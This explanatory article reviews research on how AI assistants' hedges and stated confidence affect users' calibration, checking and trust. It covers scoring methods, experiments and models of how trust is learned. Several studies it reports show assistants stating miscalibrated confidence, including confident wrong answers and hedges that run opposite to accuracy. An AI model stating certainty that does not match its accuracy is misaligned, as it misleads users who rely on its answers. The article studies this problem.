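# How repeated use of an AI assistant that hedges changes the way people judge, doubt and check

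## What could change in the user, and how one would know

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often attach a warning, or hedge, to their answers. A hedge may be a phrase such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", a probability, a highlighted word, or a standing notice that the system makes mistakes. A hedging assistant is one that regularly gives such warnings. Reading hedges over months and years may change people's epistemic habits, meaning how sure they tend to be, when they check a claim, and when they ask instead of working something out.

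A user who asks such an assistant ten questions a day about medicines, tax rules, history and broken code gets 3,650 answers in a year. If one in five contains a hedge, the user reads 730 hedged answers.

The user might learn from the assistant's hedges. Each hedge pairs a question with a grade of certainty, and someone who reads enough of them may start to notice which kinds of question get a "probably". *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) argues for this sort of learning by observation. An AI's probability is easy to display and shows how certain another capable judge is in each case. A learner might pick up the regularities behind these probabilities and use them in their own judgments. If so, by the end of the year the user would think more in degrees of certainty, including about claims that no assistant had graded.

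The rival prediction is that users stop judging how certain an answer is because the assistant already does it. People who expect a warning on doubtful answers have less reason to assess the doubt themselves, and may come to treat a missing warning as a guarantee. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026), which covers more than 500 empirical studies, raises the related concern that fluent AI answers may make people worse at monitoring their own thinking and at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Older research on automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that is usually right, also supports the prediction.

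The two predictions are hard to tell apart while the assistant is present, because a user who has learned when to say "probably" sounds as sensible as one who repeats the assistant's "probably". The two users differ when they have to answer a new question alone. Using the assistant may also change nothing, or it may make the user more cautious about everything without making them better at telling which claims deserve caution. The usual way of scoring probabilities can detect that last case.

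### Scoring a person's certainty

People are well calibrated when their stated certainty matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability turn out true. Resolution is how well someone's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. A quiz player who knows that 60% of the statements are true and answers "60%" every time has perfect calibration but no resolution.

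The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities (p) and the outcomes (y), where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect judge scores 0, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of a split that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

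Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, one sorts the claims into groups by the probability the person stated. Reliability is the squared gap between that probability and the share of claims in the group that are true, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Despite its name, it measures error, so a low value is good. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged in the same way, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the overall share of true claims, so it depends only on the questions.

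If a user assigns a probability of 80% to each of ten claims and six are true, the calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. Resolution is zero because all ten claims are in one group, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.04 − 0 + 0.24, or 0.28. Calculating it directly gives the same result. The six true claims add 0.04 each and the four false ones add 0.64 each, which totals 2.8, or 0.28 per claim. The table compares this user with two others who judge the same claims.

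| Probabilities stated | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five (four true), 40% on five (two true) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The user who says 80% throughout is over-extreme, meaning that their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than their knowledge warrants. This is the most common error in human probability judgments. Becoming more cautious in general corrects it, moving the user from the top row to the middle one, and a year of reading "I'm not sure" might have that effect. In a one-session experiment, novices who watched a cautious AI judge white blood cells changed in roughly this way.

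To reach the bottom row, a user must know which claims are weak. Zhu and Ebert, who work on evaluating weather forecasts, make the same distinction for forecasting systems. A statistician can in principle always correct poor reliability afterwards, but no such correction improves resolution. So a lower Brier score after a year with a hedging assistant would not by itself show that the user had become better at telling which claims are weak. One would also need to know whether reliability, resolution or both had changed.

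These scores need a lot of data. Even if a user's 80% judgments are right 80% of the time in the long run, six or fewer out of ten will come true about one time in eight. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 judgments or more, according to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that splitting a score into parts requires rounded probabilities, gives biased estimates of those parts, and suits a run of questions of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. It is therefore a poor fit for a year of questions about tax, medicine and history. An experimenter would do better to give everyone the same test than to score whatever people happened to ask.

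### Four things to measure

Researchers can measure an epistemic habit only in part, through how confident users are in their own answers, how certain they think the assistant is, how they check answers, and how well they judge without help.

To measure confidence, the experimenter asks how probable it is that the answer just given is correct, and scores the replies as above. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that a slider running from "guessing" to "certain" does not yield probabilities and cannot test calibration, even if it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Timing also matters, because only measurements taken after people stop using the AI can show whether a change outlasts its presence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 predictions about incomes alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and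 40 alone again, and recorded their self-confidence in all three blocks. The final block came directly after the one with the AI.

Judging how certain the assistant is of its answers is a separate skill from judging one's own answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. The calibration gap is how much less closely people's confidence tracks the model's accuracy than the model's confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much less well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's does. A user who learns how reliable the assistant's hedges are should narrow both gaps.

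The quality of an assistant's hedges limits what a user can gain from them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their incorrect ones. On realistic factual questions, scores cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A user who interpreted every hedge correctly but had no other information would still accept some wrong answers.

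Checking means testing an answer against something other than the assistant that gave it. Software can log searches and opened sources, though opening a page does not prove that the user understood it. The total amount of checking is also ambiguous. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used a chatbot's stated confidence to decide where to put their effort. Users who do this well will check hedged answers more and confident ones less, and may check less overall. Complacent users will also check less overall. A more useful measure is how often the checked answers are wrong.

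Unaided judgment is how often users are right about new questions after the assistant is taken away, and how well their certainty matches their accuracy. It is the strongest evidence of whether users have learned or merely outsourced their judgment, because they can no longer score well by repeating the assistant's hedges. It need not change along with the other three. A person could become an expert at reading one assistant's hedges and be no better, or somewhat worse, at judging a claim without hedges.

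### The experiment that would settle it

Trattner has written a protocol for a neighbouring problem, what people retain after using AI to verify claims, and most of it carries over. His central quantity is the epistemic transfer effect, the average difference in later performance between people assigned to one kind of practice and people assigned to another:

Transfer effect = average of [later score after practice c − later score after practice k]

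Participants have to take the later test without the assistant or anything equivalent to it. The test has to use claims they have not seen before, or it may measure memory. It also has to come after a delay, so that a passing state of mind is not mistaken for a lasting change. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups for studies of repeated professional or educational use, since a test after one week cannot establish effects over months.

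To test the effect of hedging, researchers would first measure participants' calibration, resolution and checking. They would then randomly assign each person to a hedging assistant or to the same assistant with the hedges removed and the substance of its answers unchanged. Participants would use it for weeks for their own purposes. Some time later, both groups would answer new questions without any AI. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than sampling error would be the effect of the hedges.

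More comparison groups would make the result clearer. One group could work without an assistant, which would show whether using an assistant at all had helped or harmed. Trattner's invented figures illustrate why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. AI has then added nothing compared with practice without it, but ten percentage points compared with no practice. Another group could receive hedges placed at random. If its members changed as much as people who saw informative hedges, the cause would be cautious language in general.

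A drop in performance when the assistant is removed does not by itself show that users have lost skill, since it may mean only that the assistant was useful. Dropout could also bias the results. If hedges irritate people and the most impatient leave, those who stay with the hedging assistant will be unusually patient, and comparing only the remaining users will make that assistant look better than it is. The analysis has to account for everyone assigned to a group, including those who left.

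An experiment of this size is feasible. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to altered or unmodified versions for another eight. Of these, 2,566 completed the final survey. The study tested persuasion and did not vary hedging, but its result bears on whether laboratory findings can be extrapolated. Eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

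Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to opportunity, because the policy never came up in conversation for 40% of the people with the covertly persuasive chatbot. Users would see hedges far more often, since almost any answer can contain one, but an experimenter would still need to count how many each person saw.

### What other designs leave open

Most experiments on AI assistance last a single session. Random assignment lets them establish cause, but they are too short to show whether a habit forms. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people and found that performance dropped sharply when people lost access to the AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes. These experiments do not show whether the effect would build up with prolonged use or fade as people adapt.

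Even repeated behavior within a session doesn't show a lasting change in the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that participants who received no feedback on their own thinking handed an item to the AI 69.7% of the time after handing over the previous one. They made these choices in one sitting, under one set of rewards, and might behave differently the following week. Neither experiment compared an assistant that hedges with one that does not.

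Surveys cover longer periods and are useful for tracking attitudes, but they don't measure how well people judge. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users in three waves, and in the last, 69.6% said that using AI for professional problem-solving was not cheating. Users' reports of checking don't measure how often they check, either. Users quoted in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) describe checking as a standing practice. One calls the chatbot a "Teammate without judgment but you have to double check with it", but may check every answer or very few.

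Before-and-after studies do test performance, sometimes over weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real from fake news with a chatbot that argued for the correct verdict. Straight after the AI sessions, participants judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much of the decline, if any, came from boredom or a harder batch of items.

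This problem remains under random assignment if every group gets a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. They could compare voice with text, but they note that the overall falls in loneliness and socialising might be due to holidays or the season. Heavier users were also lonelier, though either could have caused the other. A study that only counted hedges would have the same problem, because people who ask harder questions probably see more hedges and may have had different habits of doubt from the start.

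## How assistants hedge, and how readers react to a single hedge

When an assistant writes "probably", the word may reflect an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong, or only the way people usually write about the subject. Which of these is true affects what a user could learn from a year of hedged answers.

### Where hedges come from

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing among them. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* gives an invented example in which the model's preferred answer has a probability of 0.46. By that figure the answer is more likely wrong than right, but a reader who sees only the fluent explanation is 95% sure it is right.

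The probability a model assigns to a free-form answer doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be true, because the model could have put the same answer in many other words. Researchers therefore show the model its own answer, ask whether it is "true" or "false", and compare the probabilities it assigns to those two words.

A developer can measure agreement among repeated answers without access to the model's internal numbers. If the developer asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and seven answers name the same year, agreement is 70%. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

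The assistant can also report its own confidence, as a percentage or a phrase. It generates this report in the same way as the rest of its text, so the report need not match the underlying probabilities. Steyvers's team cites evidence that self-reports are less accurate than internal probabilities. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that after training on human preferences, models' word probabilities become less well calibrated while the percentages they state become better calibrated.

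A fixed disclaimer, such as a notice under the chat window, comes from the company and involves no estimate of whether a given answer is right. Because it is the same for every answer, it can't help readers pick out the wrong ones.

Most users see only the self-reports and the disclaimers. To show the hidden measures in the text, developers can calculate a model's confidence from its probabilities or from repeated answers, turn the result into a phrase, and train the model to write that phrase. The phrase can apply to a word, a step of reasoning or a whole answer. Such training is still uncommon in research. Of 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 78% simply prompted a model to state its confidence. Most used numbers, and only 19% studied hedges that fit naturally into a sentence, the kind people see in everyday chat.

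### What else shapes a hedge

Ordinary training gives models habits of phrasing that have little to do with how uncertain an answer is. Models first learn from text in which the language of certainty varies by genre. Ulmer and colleagues found that "100%" appears very often in newspapers, where people quoted in articles like to be absolutely certain, while "50%" is more common in books and Reddit comments. Developers later adjust the model using reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. In work that Ulmer and colleagues review, reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores, so training on these scores discourages even useful hedges.

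How an assistant hedges also depends on the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to commercial models such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and varied the roles assigned to the model and the user. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their certainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When the model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both ways. Calibration varied drastically between settings, even though the questions were identical. Across these settings and a further test on school and university subjects, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy reached 44 percentage points in the worst case. At one extreme, phrases of doubt appeared on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones; at the other, they appeared more often on right answers than on wrong ones.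 If a user gets more hedges at work than at home, the difference may come from the tone of the conversation.

Developers' published rules are stricter than this behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when an error could harm someone's finances or health. It ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer.

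The ranking treats hedging a right answer as a small failure, so an assistant that follows it will leave some doubtful answers unhedged. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −1. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a plain answer scores p − (1 − p) on average and a hedged answer scores 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p). Hedging is then better than answering plainly when p is below about 71%, and giving no answer is best when p is below about 38%. If a plain wrong answer loses 5 points instead, as it might for a drug dose, hedging is better than answering plainly up to about 96%.

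Under such a rule, an unhedged answer might have a 75% chance of being right if it is about film history and a 97% chance if it is about a drug. Readers who take a missing hedge as a guarantee would sometimes be misled on both topics, but far more often about films.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also sets high standards of honesty, and the notes in *Claude's Constitution* list calibration among its principles. Models do not always follow their written rules, though. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the whole Model Spec and used another model to grade the responses. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores combine honesty with style, instruction-following and other criteria, so they do not measure how well the models hedge.

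### How often assistants hedge, and how accurately

By default, the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 seldom hedged. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge was on a wrong answer, about 89% of its errors came without one.

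Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how well models choose expressions of certainty or doubt when instructed to include one. They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. People then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak ("I think"), moderate ("most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure"), and classifiers trained on their ratings sorted the Llama models' expressions.

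GPT-4o's strong wording gave some indication of accuracy in English, where 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of its answers overall. In other languages, more of its strongly worded answers were wrong: about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model's wording gave almost no indication of accuracy. In German, 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, the same as its error rate across all questions.

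The models' wording also followed the conventions of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, compared with about 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% were strong. GPT-4o would therefore seem less confident to a Japanese reader than to a Chinese one, despite similar accuracy.

The leading assistants of late 2026 are several generations newer than these models, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The experiments on readers described next depend less on the model, because the researchers mostly controlled the hedges.

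### What one hedge does to a reader

Readers differ widely in what they take a hedge to mean. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues review found that people use and interpret "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also take the word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, for example when a doctor uses it about deafness rather than insomnia.

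*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early experiment on hedging chatbots, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For each of the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could search the internet.

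| Group | Correct overall | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points and lowered agreement with the assistant from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") moved both in the same direction, but by amounts that could have been due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy or agreement, so these results don't show that only first-person hedges work. The groups did differ in willingness to use the assistant again. First-person hedges lowered this from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and impersonal hedges did not lower it.

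When the assistant was wrong, people who saw either kind of hedge still did much worse than people who had no assistant. One reason is that they checked less. People without the assistant used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people whose assistant gave unhedged answers. In the group shown first-person hedges, the share was 23% when the assistant didn't hedge and only 34% when it did.

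The hedges in this experiment were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because the assistant was wrong half the time and almost any extra caution was useful. Kim and colleagues estimate that an impersonal hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 11.7 points when the assistant's answer was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the answer was wrong. If readers reacted the same way to a more accurate assistant, random impersonal hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is roughly 70%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but most current assistants exceed both on everyday questions, so their hedges would have to fall mainly on wrong answers to do more good than harm.

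Seeing a few first-person hedges may also have made people warier of the assistant's other answers. In the same analysis, when the assistant was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The impersonal group showed no such effect, at 32.8%. Participants spent about 20 minutes on the experiment, and those in the hedged groups each saw four hedged answers. The user in the earlier example, who reads 730 hedged answers a year, sees four in two days. The experiment cannot show whether such wariness grows over the following months or whether users stop noticing the hedges.

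Readers' explanations suggest that a hedge could either prompt people to check an answer or be ignored. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the assistant had failed to find or understand an answer to that particular question, which is a reason to check. Five thought the hedge was meant to encourage them to check. A few thought the assistant hedged to avoid liability, to seem more human, or because it was not allowed to give medical advice. People who see hedges as legal caution have little reason to act on them, and a year of hedges on correct answers might persuade more people to see them that way.

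### What readers miss without a hedge

Readers can also try to judge whether an answer is correct from how it is written. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people, who each estimated how likely each of 40 answers from a language model was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, on questions chosen to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence.

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Readers also trusted the answers to the multiple-choice questions too much. When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the lead author's university described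 this as a general tendency to overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025).

Most of the model's information about which answers were weak therefore never reached the reader. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty raised readers' confidence, for every model and type of question.

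Readers also trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a hedged answer with no explanation. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after reading the long versions. An assistant that explains at length why it is unsure may therefore restore some of the confidence its hedge removed.

To see what accurate hedges would do, the researchers reanalysed only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did with ordinary explanations. But readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because most readers lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time,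 while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

People's reaction to the phrases cannot have come from experience with these models. Each phrase appeared about equally often on every question, whatever the model's confidence, so heeding the hedges did not help readers. People had learned what "I am not sure" means from ordinary conversation. The study does not show how they would read the phrase after finding it useful or useless many times.

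### The same hedge in different languages

People who grow up with different languages have spent years around different amounts of hedging. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up.

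People relied on strong expressions 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English, and they also relied more on weak and moderate expressions in Japanese. Multiplying the rate of reliance on strong expressions by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong gives a rough probability that a reader will accept a confident error.

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
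|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The product combines geography questions with academic ones, so it is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often anyone will be misled. Japanese had the most hedges and the highest risk. The researchers attribute this to people discounting hedges in Japanese because they are so common. If so, users of an assistant that hedges constantly might start to discount its hedges too. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the participants learned how to read "I think" from a lifetime of speaking with people, and their reading may reflect politeness more than frequency.

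Earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely even more on plain answers, with no expression of certainty, than on confidently worded ones. Removing phrases such as "I'm certain" would therefore do little to reduce reliance. Rathi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, so trust does not always fall as an assistant expresses more doubt.

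### When the stated confidence is wrong

Some studies give the AI's confidence as a percentage or a label instead of a phrase, and deliberately misstate it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

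The overconfident display increased misuse, in which people adopt wrong advice, to 41%, compared with 28% for the well-calibrated AI. The underconfident display increased disuse, in which people reject correct advice, to 83%, compared with 73% for the well-calibrated AI. Both kinds of miscalibration reduced the benefit of the advice by about the same amount. The well-calibrated AI improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed what was wrong with its confidence scores, and most thought the scores were appropriate.

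Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found larger effects with simple labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and scripted advice that was right half the time, marked with high, medium or low confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high on right answers, low on wrong ones), but by only 2 points when it did not.

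Underconfidence did more damage than overconfidence in this study. When people first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice labelled low-confidence, they rejected it more often than they accepted it. When people first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice labelled high-confidence, most kept their own answer. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice probably protected them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot usually reads its answer before forming their own.

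Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label miscalibrated when it doesn't match whether the answer was right, but even a perfectly calibrated assistant is sometimes right when it says "30%", and their definition would count each of those right answers as miscalibrated. Their result is better read as showing how much readers gain from resolution, which is how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. No real assistant does this perfectly, so the 20-point gain is closer to the most readers could gain than to what they should expect. Participants also rated the advice as more useful when its label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87), although a low label was what they needed when the advice was wrong. Companies that train assistants on user ratings face the same preference.

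Warning people that an AI was miscalibrated did little to improve their accuracy. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each person whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. With the underconfident AI, the warning did not significantly change misuse, disuse or the gain in accuracy.

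People lost trust in the AI's predictions when its confidence scores were unreliable, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. A reader who knows that an AI with 70% accuracy claims 80% on average could instead subtract ten points from each score and keep using the advice. Ten photographs may have been too few for people to learn this correction, and they got no feedback on the 30 that followed. The experiment therefore measured their first response to an unreliable score, and it doesn't show what they would do after seeing the outcomes of hundreds of answers.

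## How users learn what an assistant's hedges are worth

Users get outcome feedback when they find out whether an assistant's answers were right. With enough of it, they could learn how often the assistant is right overall, and how much more often it is right when it sounds sure than when it hedges. In most of the experiments on single hedges, people got little or no outcome feedback, so their reactions came mainly from habits they already had.

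### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. They recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

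The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder did not help. Participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The program counted the AI as right half the time for everyone, but Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of confidence signal.

| Confidence signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
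|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The first three groups ended up almost equally accurate, so people can learn to adjust for an AI that consistently overstates or understates its confidence. People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten.

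People with the reversed signal began below chance because they trusted high confidence, and 44% of them failed to get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Real hedges can also be reversed, as Ulmer and colleagues found, and many users might be slow to notice.

### How one mistake changes the next reading

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model of how people turn the AI's stated confidence (c) into their own estimate that it is right (v):

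log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the person's estimate whatever the AI's confidence. Sensitivity, w, is the weight the person gives that confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every percentage at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores the percentages, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

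After each trial, people compare their estimate with the outcome (g), which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and it changes both quantities:

new b = b + learning rate × (g − v)

new w = w + learning rate × (g − v) × log-odds(c)

On average, people started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. For illustration, suppose the learning rate is 0.18, the centre of the range Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model, and the AI claims to be 80% sure. The log-odds of 80% is 1.39, so the person's estimate has a log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39, or 1.56, which is about 83%.

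The answer then turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.83. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.83, or 0.45, and sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.39, or 0.48. The next time the AI says it is 80% sure, the person's estimate has log-odds of 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.39, or 1.12, which is a probability of about 75%.

If the answer had been right, the estimate would have risen only from 83% to 84%, because the person already expected it to be right. A confident error also changes how people judge answers the AI doubts. In this example, the estimate for a claim the AI rates at 20% rises from 41% to 45%, because the AI's confidence, whether high or low, now seems less informative.

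A wrong answer damages trust less if the AI was unsure of it. If the AI had claimed only 20% confidence and been wrong, baseline trust would have fallen by half as much, to 0.53. Sensitivity would have risen to 0.79, because the AI's doubt was justified. In the experiments reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident errors lowered people's trust over many later interactions.

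According to the fitted model, people initially treated a 50% claim as about 65% likely to be right. After 50 trials, they treated it as about 13% likely in the overconfident group and 92% likely in the underconfident group. In the overconfident group, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). In the underconfident group, it changed faster after right answers (0.51, against 0.14 after wrong ones). Both groups therefore learned more about the AI's general reliability from the outcomes that exposed its bias.

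In the reversed group, participants who learned the pattern ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. The others ended at almost zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence. A user who has seen many useless or misleading hedges might also start ignoring them.

These signals were much clearer than an assistant's hedges. They separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where language models typically reach 0.70 to 0.85. Even in the standard group, an AI that claimed 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time. With a noisier signal, hedged answers would often be right and confident ones wrong, so users would need to see more outcomes to find the pattern.

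### Learning what "probably" means

People usually hedge in words, and listeners can quickly learn how a particular speaker uses those words if they can see the odds. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed people short videos of an adult answering a child who wanted a gumball of a certain colour. Participants could see the machine and judge what share of its gumballs had that colour. When the share was 60%, a cautious speaker told the child "you might get" one, while a confident speaker said "you'll probably get" one.

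After 20 to 25 videos, participants expected the cautious speaker to use "might" for a wider range of probabilities, and the confident speaker to use "probably" for a wider range. People differ in how much they adapt, and *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*, which reanalyses data from Schuster and Degen, links these differences to how well people update what they hold in working memory.

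Users do not see the probability an assistant means by "probably". At most they learn whether each answer was right, which is much weaker evidence. If "probably" means 60%, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight of ten such answers will be right. Ten outcomes are therefore too few to reliably distinguish that assistant from one whose "probably" means 80%.

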